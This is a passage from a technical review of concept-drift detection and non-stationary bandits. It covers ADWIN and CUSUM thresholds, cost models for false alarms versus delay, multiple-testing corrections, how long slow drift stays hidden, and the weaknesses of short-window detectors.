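| Random forest, retrained on latest data | 81.9 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 58.4 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data | 78.2 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 55.0 |

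On the electricity data, ADWIN raised the accuracy of naive Bayes by six points, while resetting on a schedule raised it by ten. Repeating the previous label also beat ADWIN, so ADWIN's gain may not be evidence of successful detection. On the forest data, repeating the previous label beat every other method in the study.

The insect streams, where researchers know that conditions changed, provide stronger evidence for detection. Repeating the previous label fails there, and ADWIN improved naive Bayes by about six to ten points, while scheduled resets had little effect or made it worse. A better schedule might have narrowed the gap, since 60 items is very little data for learning to tell six classes apart.

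Gower-Winter and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector compares samples from two stretches of data, not the distributions at two moments, so the result depends on how it divides the stream. Suppose a mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 across a window. If the detector splits the window in the middle, it compares averages of 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of only 5. Moving the split toward one end gives a better estimate of the mean at that end but a worse one at the other. With real data, people also rarely know whether or when the distribution changed, so they can rarely check whether an alarm was correct.

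The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector in these experiments. Two random forests retrained on a schedule had median ranks of 3 and 4 across the 11 streams, close to the adaptive forest's 2, while the best detector paired with a single tree or naive Bayes had a median rank of 9. When the adaptive forest also had to wait for scheduled updates, at least one of the two retrained forests beat it on every stream. But which of the two did best varied by stream, and someone choosing in advance would not have known which to use. The forest retrained on all past data beat the adaptive forest on eight streams, and the one retrained on only the latest data beat it on seven.

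The objection is strongest for steady drift, where there is no single change point to find. For an abrupt change, whether the mean differed before and after a given time is a well-defined question, even if the answer is uncertain. An agent that only needs a good current estimate doesn't have to verify each alarm. Komiyama and colleagues prove that, over T observations with N abrupt changes, the total error of ADWIN's estimated mean is of order √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the size or spacing of the changes. If ADWIN keeps old data after a change, the averages of the old and new data must be close, so the old data can't bias the estimate much. They also prove a bound for gradual change, which a later section covers.

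That theorem is about the mean of a single stream, but a classifier has to learn how labels depend on many features. How much it needs a detector depends partly on its design. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) notes that a classifier with a limited buffer of recent examples recovers from a change by itself as new examples replace the old ones. A Hoeffding tree retains what it learned from all past data, so it stays outdated after a permanent change unless the agent resets or replaces part of it.

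Gower-Winter and colleagues still want detectors that identify where and how the data have changed, and they acknowledge that much of the field developed to save computation. Scheduled retraining can take a lot of computation. On the largest dataset, with 581,012 items, they retrained their forests only every 5,000 items, compared with every 50 on most of the others. An error-based detector can avoid some of that retraining, but it needs a steady supply of correct labels.

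## Setting the threshold: needless restarts against late ones

A detector's threshold determines its average run length γ. A larger γ reduces needless restarts but delays necessary ones, so the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose an agent runs for T steps, during which N changes each shift the mean by Δ. The agent loses Δ per step from each change until the alarm, and each needless restart costs it C while it relearns what it already knew. It can expect about T/γ false alarms. By the delay law, each change takes about ln γ / K observations to detect, where K is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. The total cost is therefore

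TC/γ + NΔ ln γ / K,

which is smallest at

γ* = TCK / (NΔ).

The table applies this to data with variance 1, for which K = Δ²/2, with T = 100,000, C = 50 and N = 5.

| Δ | K | γ* | False alarms per run | Their cost | Delay per change | Its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 250,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 99 | 249 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 50,000 | 2 | 100 | 2,164 | 1,082 |

γ should be lower for smaller changes. Each step of delay does less harm, but there are so many more of them that delay matters more overall.

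At the optimal threshold γ*, the loss from delay is ln γ* times the loss from false alarms, or about 12 times in the first row. Making the two losses equal would require a γ of about 25,000 and raise the total loss from 269 to about 405. A γ ten times too high raises it only to 297, so an agent that is unsure should lean toward a high threshold. The agent also doesn't need to know Δ precisely. If it uses a γ of 250,000 when the changes are really 0.1, its loss is only 7% above the minimum, provided that its test works for changes of any size.

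Shiryaev studied a similar trade-off in the 1960s, as Halme and Koivunen recount in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). He minimized the probability of a false alarm plus λ times the expected delay, for a single change that has the same probability (the hazard rate) of coming at each step if it hasn't come already. In the first row of the table, λ would be Δ/C, or 0.01. The best rule raises the alarm when the probability that the change has happened, given the data, passes a fixed level. A level of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. The rule requires the hazard rate instead of the N used in the cost model.

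### What the model leaves out

The delay law overstates the delay for small changes. For Δ = 0.1, the more accurate approximation in the section on statistical tests gives about 915 observations instead of 2,164, which halves the total loss. The best γ changes only slightly, to about 51,000, because the correction is nearly the same at every γ.

Treating C as constant is a more serious simplification. A false alarm shortly before a real change does little harm if the agent has to restart soon anyway. But if the change comes before the detector has collected a new baseline, the agent may miss it, and the false alarm then does far more harm than the relearning alone would.

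The model also assumes one useful observation per step. Suppose a bandit agent tries the changed arm only once every 25 rounds. For Δ = 0.5, the best average run length falls to 400 observations of that arm, or 10,000 rounds, and detection takes about 1,200 rounds instead of 99.

Some changes are too small to be worth detecting. For Δ = 0.01 the formula gives γ* = 5,000, which means 20 false alarms that together lose 1,000. Unless the shifts add up, ignoring them loses at most 0.01 per step, which also comes to 1,000, so running the detector can't do better.

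### Many records, many false alarms

An agent that monitors 100 features with γ = 250,000 for each can expect 40 false alarms in 100,000 steps, compared with 0.4 if it monitored only one. If any alarm restarts everything, the total loss from needless restarts rises from 20 to 2,000.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error equally among the tests. With m records, each needs an average run length of mγ. The cost model gives the same result when its false-alarm term becomes mTC/γ. For CUSUM, this raises the threshold by only ln m. With 100 records and Δ = 0.5, the delay rises from 99 observations to 136, and the false-alarm term is again 20. The correction is valid even if the records are correlated, though it may then be stricter than necessary.

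A bandit agent that sees one reward per round avoids much of this problem, because its T observations are split among the arms. If each arm's detector has an average run length of γ, the expected total number of false alarms is about T/γ, however many arms there are. The total rises when one action adds observations to several detectors' records. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore divide the permitted false-alarm probability by d in their theorem for DAL when an action can reveal the outcomes of several of d items or arms.

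If the agent restarts each record separately, the expected share of its alarms that are false, called the false discovery rate, may matter more. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no detector with a finite average run length can keep this rate below 1 in every situation. Even if nothing ever changes, such a detector eventually raises an alarm, and if the user stops there, every detection is false. A longer average run length delays that alarm but doesn't prevent it.

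One proposed measure, "error over patience", is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. If it is at most α, a user who expects to monitor for at most B steps has a false discovery rate of at most αB, whatever the stopping rule. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 10% over 10,000 steps therefore requires α = 1/100,000.

One way to achieve this is to compute a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each record and apply a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The agent finds the largest j for which the j highest statistics are all at least m/(jα), and declares a change in those j records. With 100 records, the statistic for a lone change has to reach 10 million, but if ten records change at once, each of their statistics has to reach only 1 million. For Δ = 0.5, that shortens the delay from about 129 observations to 111. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable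 Sensor Networks* (2025) covers false discovery control when new streams join during monitoring, as new advertisements might join a bandit problem.

An agent that restarts everything doesn't need to identify which records changed, so it can pool evidence from all of them. But pooling has its own cost when the new means are unknown. Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on the evidence needed in the worst case, which is about

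ln γ + (m/2) ln ln γ.

For 100 records and γ = 250,000, the first term is 12 and the second is 126. If only one record changes, separate tests with a Bonferroni correction avoid most of the second term, because the correction adds only 4.6. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations with 100 streams, the methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when one stream changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed.

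### The level in the proofs and the level in practice

DAL's theorem requires a false-alarm probability δ below 1/T for each record, while its experiments use 1/√T and the simpler GLR threshold that Besson and colleagues recommend. The threshold in Huang and Veeravalli's proof is

6 ln(1 + ln n) + 2.5 ln(4n^(3/2)/δ) + 11,

where n is the number of observations in the record. The table compares these choices for T = 100,000, late in the run, when n is also about 100,000. The delays are for a shift of 0.5 with variance 1, ignoring noise.

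| Threshold formula | δ | Threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, ln(n^(3/2)/δ) | 1/√T | 23 | 184 |
| Simpler, ln(n^(3/2)/δ) | 1/T | 29 | 230 |
| From the proof | 1/T | 102 | 813 |

Most of the difference comes from the formula, not from δ. The proof needs a small δ because it assumes that one false alarm can ruin the rest of the run. With ten arms, five changes and a maximum loss of 1 per round, the false-alarm part of the regret bound for bandits is 60 for δ = 1/T but about 19,000 for δ = 1/√T. If a false alarm causes only one needless restart, with a loss of C = 50, the expected loss for δ = 1/√T is less than 10, since the chance of any false alarm is at most 19%. This looser level is therefore sensible whenever the agent can recover from a false alarm, as the simulations in the section on bandits suggest.

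### Thresholds that adjust themselves

The best γ depends on quantities that the agent rarely knows and that may themselves change. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, propose adjusting the threshold after each alarm according to which response would have worked best. Their method, DTD, works with an existing drift detector and processes the stream in chunks of about 1,000 items. When the detector's statistic crosses the threshold, DTD runs three classifiers side by side for the next few chunks:

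- One has adapted to the previous chunk, as if the alarm had come too late. If it is the most accurate, DTD lowers the threshold to the previous chunk's statistic.
- Another has adapted to the current chunk. If it wins, the threshold stays the same.
- The last is the old classifier, kept as if the alarm were false. If it wins, DTD raises the threshold to just above the statistic that caused the alarm.

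The winner then takes over the predictions. The comparison takes up to three times the usual computation while it lasts. Varying its length from one to ten chunks made little difference in tests.

Lu and colleagues support the idea with three theorems, which establish less than their wording suggests. The first is that perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the best accuracy. Their clearest example is a change that lasts for a single item. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate, but after a restart it is only 70% accurate for 200 items while it relearns. Detecting the one-item change perfectly causes at least 40 extra mistakes, while ignoring it causes at most one. This is correct, but it assumes that every alarm triggers a restart. An agent that archived its old classifier could detect the change and make almost no extra mistakes. Similarly, in the cost model, a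 restart is worthwhile only if the change lasts more than C/Δ steps after the alarm, or 100 steps for Δ = 0.5.

The second theorem is that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and method of adaptation. The proof compares a permanent change with an identical one that lasts for only one item. A threshold sensitive enough to detect the permanent change immediately will also react to the brief one. The proof doesn't show how much performance an ordinary fixed threshold loses.

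The third is that the best sequence of thresholds is at least as accurate as the best fixed threshold, which follows almost by definition because a fixed threshold is a sequence that never changes. The proof also includes an argument that the sequence is strictly better when segments have different best thresholds. That argument uses thresholds chosen in hindsight for each segment and adds up the results as if the segments were independent, although the classifier carries what it has learned from one segment into the next. The theorem doesn't show that an algorithm can find good thresholds while the data are arriving, so the case for DTD rests on its experiments.

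The most striking result is on data from 58,000 airline flights, where the task is to predict delays. With naive Bayes and the HDDM-W detector, DTD reduced the number of alarms from 36 to three and raised accuracy from 48.64% to 58.31%. The starting accuracy was no better than random guessing, which would get about 50% right. On the same data, the gain was just 1.3 percentage points when the classifier learned only after alarms, and 0.4 points with a Hoeffding tree that learned continuously.

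DTD improved accuracy in most of the other comparisons too. The largest gains came with a neural network, including a rise from 77.7% to 94.1% on one simulated stream. Accuracy fell in some comparisons, for example from 55.6% to 52.2% on the airline data for HDDM-A with naive Bayes when the classifier learned only after alarms. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to a candidate that happens to do well during the short comparison. Because they measured accuracy but not delays or false alarms, their results show that DTD often makes restarts more useful but leave open whether it detects changes more reliably.

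### When one mistake is much worse

Lowering the threshold gives little protection when delay is catastrophic, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of γ. Suppose each late step in the first example incurs a loss of 50 instead of 0.5. The best γ falls from 250,000 to 2,500, and expected false alarms rise from 0.4 to 40, but the delay falls only from 99 observations to 63. Doubling the information in each observation, perhaps with a better sensor, would halve the delay at the original γ without adding false alarms.

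The harm from a delay may also compound, as when a fault spreads through a power grid. Halme and Koivunen describe a result by Poor (1998) for a penalty in which each step of delay adds β times as much as the step before. With β = 1.05, the penalty for a delay of 100 steps is about 2,600 times the penalty for a delay of one. The best test is then a CUSUM that adds ln β to its sum at every step, with a threshold that keeps the required average run length. For a shift of 0.5, this addition raises the sum's average movement per step from −0.125 to −0.076 before the change and from 0.125 to 0.174 after it. If β exceeded about 1.13, the sum would rise on average even when nothing had changed, and the alarm would work much like a scheduled restart.

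Frequent false alarms can also slow the response when a person has to act on them. With 40 false alarms and five real ones, only one alarm in nine is genuine. Suppose the operator tires of checking them all and investigates one in nine at random. A real change then sets off nine alarms on average before anyone responds, which takes about 560 observations. That is nearly six times as long as the response would take at the original, higher threshold with an operator who checked every alarm, and the delay has no limit if the operator switches the monitor off.

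Drift detectors can easily raise alarms that often. When Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested detectors on flight records, most combinations of detector and classifier or distance measure raised an alarm on both of the unchanged days.

A lower warning threshold like DDM's can reduce this conflict, because it triggers only minor, automatic preparations for a restart. If each preparation carries a penalty of 1 instead of 50, the best γ for the warning in the first example is 5,000. The agent then begins preparing after about 68 observations instead of 99, but makes 20 needless preparations per run, which the operator doesn't have to see.

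## Slow drift: how far the truth moves before an alarm

A mean that drifts gradually has no single change point for a test to find. A test that compares older observations with newer ones still raises an alarm eventually, because the two averages move apart as data accumulate. A calculation shows how long this takes and how far the mean has moved by then. It uses expected values, so noise affects the result only through the threshold.

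### The hiding time of a steady drift

Suppose an agent has just restarted with no data. The mean rises by c per step, and each observation has standard deviation σ. After n steps, the test tries every split of the record into an older and a newer part. Wherever the split falls, the midpoints of the two parts are n/2 steps apart, so their averages differ by cn/2. The comparison is least noisy when the parts are equally long, and the difference between the averages then has standard deviation

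√( σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) ) = 2σ/√n.

The test raises an alarm when the difference reaches z of these standard deviations, so cn/2 = 2zσ/√n. Solving for n gives

n = (4zσ/c)^(2/3),

and by then the mean has moved by

cn = c^(1/3) (4zσ)^(2/3).

The table uses σ = 0.5, the largest possible standard deviation for clicks and other observations between 0 and 1. The middle columns use z = 4. The last two columns use the threshold that Besson and colleagues recommend for the GLR test, with δ = 0.05.

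| Drift per step | Steps to alarm, z = 4 | Movement by then | Steps to alarm, GLR threshold | Movement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,857 | 0.186 | 2,270 | 0.227 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 40,000 | 0.040 | 53,700 | 0.054 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 862,000 | 0.0086 | 1,240,000 | 0.0124 |

Slower drift takes longer to detect, but the mean moves less before the alarm. If the drift is 100 times slower, the alarm takes about 22 times as long, and the mean moves less than a quarter as far in that time.

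A z of 4 keeps the arithmetic simple but is too low for a long run, because a test that checks every split after every observation gives noise many chances to reach it. The GLR threshold corresponds to a z between 5.4 and 6.9 in these three rows. Raising z lengthens the hiding time fairly slowly, since the hiding time grows only as z^(2/3). Komiyama and colleagues' version of ADWIN, with δ = 1/T³ and a run of a million steps, corresponds to a z of about 12.9. At a drift of 10⁻⁶, it takes about 87,000 steps to raise an alarm, roughly twice as long as with a z of 4.

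If the click rate from the first section takes 10,000 steps to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, c is 0.00002, and with z = 4 the first alarm comes after about 5,400 steps, when the rate has fallen by 0.11. If the same fall takes a million steps, the agent restarts about every 117,000 steps, each time the rate has fallen by another 0.023. A steady drift that totals less than 0.008 over the million steps triggers no alarm.

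A bandit agent may try an arm much less often than once per round. If it tries an arm every 100 rounds, a drift of 10⁻⁶ per round becomes 10⁻⁴ per observation, so the first row of the table applies. The alarm takes 1,857 observations, or about 186,000 rounds, and the mean moves by 0.186, instead of the 0.04 it would move if the agent tried the arm every round. In general, trying an arm k times less often multiplies both the time to the alarm and the movement by k^(1/3), whereas after an abrupt change the delay in rounds grows in proportion to k.

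### Whether a better test would help

The test above is given neither the old mean nor the rate of drift. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, study a detector that is given both. They assume the data are stationary until an unknown time and then keep changing, as infection counts do at the start of a new pandemic wave.

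Their theory replaces the constant KL divergence in the usual delay law with g(n), the total evidence that n observations after the change provide on average. In the limit of large γ, no detector with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case expected delay much shorter than the time g(n) takes to reach ln γ. A version of CUSUM that allows for the changing distribution achieves this bound.

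For normal data whose mean drifts by c per step, the ith observation contributes (ci)²/(2σ²), so the total is about c²n³/(6σ²). Setting this equal to ln γ gives

delay ≈ (6 ln γ)^(1/3) (σ/c)^(2/3).

The delay again scales as c^(−2/3). With c = 10⁻⁶, σ = 0.5 and γ = 1,000,000, it is about 27,500 steps. The split test needs about 48,000 steps, 1.75 times as long, to accumulate the same amount of evidence. Knowing the drift completely therefore shortens the delay by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

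Liang and colleagues find that when the mean grows exponentially, the delay grows only like the logarithm of ln γ, because evidence builds up so quickly. A change that fades is much harder to detect. If the mean returns toward its old value like 1/√n, the evidence grows only like ln n, and their guarantee no longer applies.

### What the hidden movement costs

Between restarts, the agent estimates the mean by averaging everything it has seen since the last alarm. That average lags behind a steady drift by half the movement so far, so over a whole cycle the lag averages a quarter of the movement at the alarm. For c = 10⁻⁶ and z = 4, this is 0.01 per step, and random error adds about 0.004. Both errors are proportional to c^(1/3), so over T steps the total error is of order

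T c^(1/3).

The variation budget of this drift is V = cT. Substituting c = V/T turns the total into V^(1/3) T^(2/3). Apart from constants, this is the worst-case limit that Besbes and colleagues proved for bandits. Including the number of arms, K, makes the limit (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The adversary in the proof changes the best arm abruptly at the start of each block, but a gradual change should work as well. Moving at a speed of c per round, an arm's mean reward can rise by about c^(1/3)/2 and fall back within a block of c^(−2/3) rounds, and that rise is still too small for an agent to detect reliably.

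For a drift of 10⁻⁶ per step, the best restart schedule of Besbes and colleagues has blocks of about 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. The split test restarts every 40,000 steps, which is the same order of magnitude, even though it doesn't require the variation budget V as an input.

Under this rate, if V stays fixed, a longer run means slower drift, and the loss per step shrinks like T^(−1/3). If c stays fixed, V and the regret both grow in proportion to T. An agent facing a drift of 10⁻⁶ loses about 0.01 per step however long it runs, and the drift would have to be eight times slower to halve that loss. Besbes and colleagues point out that no policy can avoid linear regret when V grows in proportion to T, and add that this agrees with an earlier result by Slivkins and Upfal (2008) for rewards that follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

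A click rate cannot drift in one direction forever, and when it turns back, the reversal can hide the drift completely. Suppose the rate rises by 0.03 over 30,000 steps, falls back over the next 30,000, and repeats. In expected values, the comparison stays below z = 4 at every split, because the test averages the highs with the lows. The agent's estimate settles near the middle of the range, so it is wrong by at most about 0.015.

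Komiyama and colleagues prove that undetected drift does limited harm whatever path it takes. Let b be the most the mean can move in one step. Consider two stretches of N observations inside ADWIN's current window. Their averages can differ by at most about 1/√N, or ADWIN would already have dropped the older one. Within each stretch the mean moves by at most bN. The mean at any two times in the window can therefore differ by no more than about

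bN + 1/√N,

apart from logarithmic factors. The two terms balance when N is about b^(−2/3), which makes both of them b^(1/3). ADWIN's window is likely to grow to at least that length, so the random error in its average is of the same order.

The result applies to a drift of at most T^(−d) per step, with d between 0 and 3/2. The expected total error is of order T^(1−d/3), up to logarithmic factors. For T = 1,000,000 and a drift of 10⁻⁶, d is 1 and the total error is of order 10,000, which matches the calculation for steady drift. At d = 3/2, the mean moves by at most 1/√T over the whole run, and the total error is of order √T, as it would be if nothing changed.

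ADWIN keeps the newer half of its window after an alarm. Under a steady drift of 10⁻⁶ with z = 4, the window shrinks from 40,000 observations to 20,000 and then grows back, and ADWIN's lag varies between 0.01 and 0.02. An agent that deletes everything after an alarm restarts with zero lag, but its first estimates are very noisy.

These calculations assume the agent sees every relevant observation, which a bandit agent does not. Suppose it tries each rejected arm every k rounds and loses a fixed amount on each trial. The trials add about 1/k to the loss per round, and the drift they miss adds about (kc)^(1/3). The best k is then of order c^(−1/4), and the loss per round is of order c^(1/4). For a drift of c = 10⁻⁶, that is about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for an agent that sees everything. Reaching the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate requires a more selective schedule, such as AdSwitch's, which tests for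 small improvements only in arms already close to the best.

### When the interval is wrong but no alarm has come

An error of 0.02 may be tolerable, but an agent that relies on its confidence interval needs the interval to contain the true mean. Suppose the interval uses the same z as the test, so its radius after n observations is zσ/√n. The average lags behind the current mean by cn/2, and the interval loses the mean when cn/2 = zσ/√n, which happens at

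n = (2zσ/c)^(2/3).

The interval first excludes the truth at (1/2)^(2/3), or 63%, of the time to the alarm. It continues to exclude the truth for the remaining 37% of each cycle, until the test fires. With c = 10⁻⁶ and z = 4, the interval first excludes the truth after about 25,200 steps, and the alarm comes at 40,000.

The gap exists because the test relies on a noisier quantity than the interval does. The difference between the averages of the two halves and the lag of the overall average are both cn/2, but the standard deviation of the difference is 2σ/√n, twice that of the overall average. The lag therefore reaches twice the interval's radius before the test can fire. In the example, the radius just before the alarm is 0.01 and the error is 0.02.

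The 37% does not depend on c, σ or z, so slower drift does not improve coverage. A stricter threshold does not improve it either if the interval widens by the same factor.

In expectation, doubling the radius closes the gap, because the wider interval stops containing the truth exactly when the alarm comes. Just before the alarm, however, the lag takes up the whole doubled radius and leaves no room for random error. Tripling the original radius provides that room, as long as the alarm isn't late.

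In practice the interval usually excludes the truth for more than 37% of each cycle, because tests tend to use a higher z than intervals. A 95% interval has a z of 1.96, while the GLR threshold at a drift of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a z of about 6.2. With these values, the interval excludes the truth for about 71% of each cycle. To cover the truth throughout the cycle, the radius must be at least 2σ/√n times the test's z, which here is more than six times the radius of the 95% interval.

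The problem is worse for the first alarm after a long quiet period. Suppose the mean stays constant for a million observations and then starts to drift by 10⁻⁶ per step. With z = 4 for both the test and the interval, those observations justify a radius of only 0.002 when the drift begins, so the interval stops containing the true mean after about 2,000 steps. The long baseline helps the test, which fires after about 24,000 steps instead of 40,000. By then the error is 0.024, or 12 times the radius.

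The click rate that rises and falls by 0.03 never triggers an alarm, so the interval keeps shrinking around the middle of the range. After a million steps, the radius is 0.002 and the interval excludes the current rate about 87% of the time, even though the estimate is still within 0.015 of that rate. A bound on the estimate's error, like the one for ADWIN, therefore doesn't make a narrow interval valid.

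Restarts are still much better than keeping all the data. Without them, a steady drift of 10⁻⁶ per step would leave an error of 0.5 after a million steps, while the confidence radius would be only 0.002.

### Drift that calls for no restart

An agent that only has to choose the best arm may not need to track every movement. If all click rates fall together, their ranking stays the same, and a restart discards useful comparisons for nothing. Suk and Kpotufe, in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, therefore count only significant shifts. They treat an arm as safe until, over some interval from round s₁ to round s₂, playing it would have lost at least

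√( K(s₂ − s₁) )

compared with always playing the best arm. This is the order of regret that an agent could suffer over the same interval even if nothing changed. A significant shift occurs when every arm has become unsafe since the last such shift.

A brief reversal in the arms' ranking does not make an arm unsafe. With two arms, an arm that falls 0.1 behind the other becomes unsafe only if the gap lasts about 200 rounds.

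The definition also works for slow drift. Suppose one of two arms stays constant while the other starts well below it and rises by c = 10⁻⁶ per round. After the rising arm overtakes, the constant arm's accumulated loss over n rounds is cn²/2, which reaches √(2n) at n = 20,000. The gap is then 0.02, and the loss since the crossing is only 200. Both arms are now unsafe, the rising one because of the long period when it was behind, so this is a significant shift. It is the only one, however long the arm keeps rising, whereas a count of change points would increase every round.

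The hiding time again scales as c^(−2/3), although this calculation involves no detector. An arm becomes unsafe at about the time an agent could reliably tell that it is no longer the best.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, eliminates arms and occasionally replays all of them for a while. It estimates the accumulated difference in reward between pairs of arms instead of tracking each arm's mean, and it restarts when it has eliminated every arm. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order √((S + 1)KT), where S is the number of significant shifts. The algorithm doesn't need S as an input, and the bound holds even when changes are small or close together.

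The same guarantee implies the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate. Suk and Kpotufe show that a phase of ℓ rounds can end in a significant shift only if the means have moved by at least about 1/√ℓ in total. If M phases of equal length fit into the run, V is at least about M√(M/T), so M is at most about V^(2/3) T^(1/3). Regret of order √(MT) is then at most V^(1/3) T^(2/3), for a fixed number of arms. META therefore achieves the best rate for slow drift as well as for abrupt changes. However, the bound as first stated includes a large logarithmic factor, log³ T, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds. A modified threshold reduces the power to about 3/2.

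Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, extend the idea to a continuous range of actions, such as prices, where similar actions have similar mean rewards. Their algorithm divides the range into 2^d bins and varies d, because finer bins locate the best action more precisely but take longer to test. Detecting a shift of size Δ takes about 2^d/Δ² rounds. The agent can leave such a shift undetected for D rounds as long as

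ΔD ≤ 4^d,

ignoring constants. With eight bins, d is 3 and the tolerable loss is 64. A shift of 1/8 can therefore remain hidden for 512 rounds, which is also how long the agent needs to detect it.

Slow drift does more harm when there are more actions to search. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case regret in this setting is of order T^(2/3) + V^(1/4) T^(3/4), and that their algorithm achieves it up to logarithmic factors. For a constant drift c, the second term is T c^(1/4). When c is 10⁻⁶ per round, this term adds about 0.03 to the regret per round, three times the figure for a few separate arms. The paper doesn't test the algorithm in practice.

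The c^(1/3) law also appears when there are infinitely many arms with no similarity between them. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Suk and Kim, 2025) recounts a result by Kim and colleagues (2022) for arms that get worse with use. If initial mean rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fall by at most ρ per round, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order ρ^(1/3) T + √T.

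Suk and Kim also allow rewards to rise, and they show that the regret bound needs to include only the falls. The agent in their model can always sample new arms, some of which are nearly perfect, so regret is measured against a constant reward of 1. If the reward of the arm it is playing rises, its regret can only shrink. Their basic algorithm adds up how far each reward falls short of 1 and restarts when the total is too large for a stationary environment. This test would not be enough in an ordinary bandit problem, where the best available reward is unknown and can rise unnoticed.

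### Experiments with drifting rewards

The theorem for DAL covers only abrupt changes, but Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested the method under drift. In one set of tests, reward parameters changed linearly from a starting value to a final value over 50,000 rounds, so no segment was stationary. DAL still performed well across all nine kinds of bandit.

It is unclear how much detection contributed to DAL's performance. In one test with two-dimensional actions, the most rewarding point moved across a grid of 441 actions. The mean reward of a fixed action changed by at most about 0.0000073 per round, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. With z = 4, the split test would need about 3,600 observations of one action to detect this drift. Few actions could be played that often in 50,000 rounds, so DAL's learner may account for much of its performance.

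A second experiment compared DAL with WeightUCB, which forgets passively by giving recent observations more weight. WeightUCB received the true variation of each run in advance. The unknown parameter followed a random walk, with each step drawn from a ball of radius δ. Gerogiannis and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each value of δ in three kinds of bandit. One was the linear bandit, and in the other two an S-shaped curve converts the weighted sum of features into the mean reward.

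| Setting | WeightUCB's regret at the smallest drift | At larger drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | higher than DAL's | lower than DAL's beyond δ of about 0.1 |
| Generalized linear | 7.3 times DAL's | still 3–4% higher, up to δ = 1 |
| Self-concordant (yes-or-no rewards) | 3.4 times DAL's | lower than DAL's beyond δ of about 1 |

Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that slow drift looks almost stationary over the learner's recent observations. DAL can then keep its data and restart only when the accumulated drift is noticeable. If the drift is fast, the learner's estimates become outdated before the detector can respond.

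This explanation fits the calculation for steady drift, but the experiment doesn't test the formula. A random walk is much less harmful than steady drift with equally small steps, because it repeatedly changes direction and typically moves only about s√n in n steps, where s is the standard deviation of a step. The split test then needs on the order of zσ/s steps, and the truth moves on the order of √(zσs) by then. For s = 10⁻⁶, z = 4 and σ = 0.5, that is about seven million steps and a movement of 0.003, compared with 40,000 steps and 0.04 for steady drift.

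The results also don't isolate the benefit of restarts. DAL and WeightUCB use different learners as well as different ways of forgetting, and the comparison doesn't include DAL's learner without a detector. At the smallest drifts, that learner alone might do nearly as well as DAL.

WeightUCB took the lead at fast drifts. In the linear test, the parameter stayed within a ball of radius 1, so a random walk with δ = 0.1 could travel from the center to the edge in about 140 rounds. In the self-concordant test, the ball had radius 3, and a random walk with δ = 1 could reach the edge in about 11 rounds.

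## When slow drift defeats the alarm, and what can be done

The calculations for steady drift are reassuring only if the test monitors the quantity that matters and compares new data with much older data, its reference does not drift along with the stream, and small errors do only small harm. Many practical systems violate at least one of these conditions.

### Short memory

Drift detectors often save memory by comparing two adjacent windows of fixed length. Suppose each window holds 1,000 observations with standard deviation 0.5. The difference between their averages then has a standard deviation of 0.022, so a test with a threshold of z = 4 raises an alarm only when the averages differ by at least 0.089. If the mean rises by 10⁻⁵ per step, the expected difference is only 0.01, and it stays there however long the drift continues because both windows move forward together.

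After 80,000 steps the mean has risen by 0.8. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of at least one alarm in that time is roughly 25% by a standard approximation, compared with 10% if the mean had stayed constant. But the test over all splits fires after about 8,600 steps, when the mean has risen by 0.086.

Windows of about 4,300 observations would be long enough for this drift, but a drift of 10⁻⁶ would need windows of 20,000. Liang and colleagues similarly require the window in a window-limited CUSUM to be at least as long as the detection delay. For a drift of 10⁻⁵ and an average run length of a million, their theory implies a window of at least 5,900. Choosing the length therefore means deciding in advance how slow a drift the test should catch. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that most detectors leave that choice to the user.

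Adding a second, longer window helps, but a slow enough decline still goes undetected. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems with a separate check for slow decline. It compares the average quality score of the last 7 days with that of the last 30 and gives a warning when the gap reaches one point. If the score falls steadily and the volume of data is constant, the gap equals 11.5 times the daily fall. A fall of 0.08 points a day produces a gap of 0.92, so the check gives no warning even though the score drops by 2.4 points a month.

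One remedy is for the agent to keep its first 1,000 observations as a fixed reference and compare the latest 1,000 with them. The drift of 10⁻⁵ then triggers an alarm after about 9,900 steps. A drift of 10⁻⁷ takes about 895,000 steps, but the mean has moved by only about 0.09 by then. The fixed reference therefore limits how far the mean can move undetected, whatever the speed of the drift, though a test over all splits would detect the slower drift once the mean had moved by 0.019.

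Harmless drift also accumulates when readings are compared with a fixed reference. *Q-TRACE* (2026) addresses this problem in detecting attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using light. As the equipment ages normally, its readings move away from those taken at installation, so the thresholds have to be higher, which makes real attacks harder to detect. The system therefore compares readings with both the preceding 48 windows and the installation data. The first comparison cancels most of the slow aging, and the second eventually reveals changes too slow for the first to detect.

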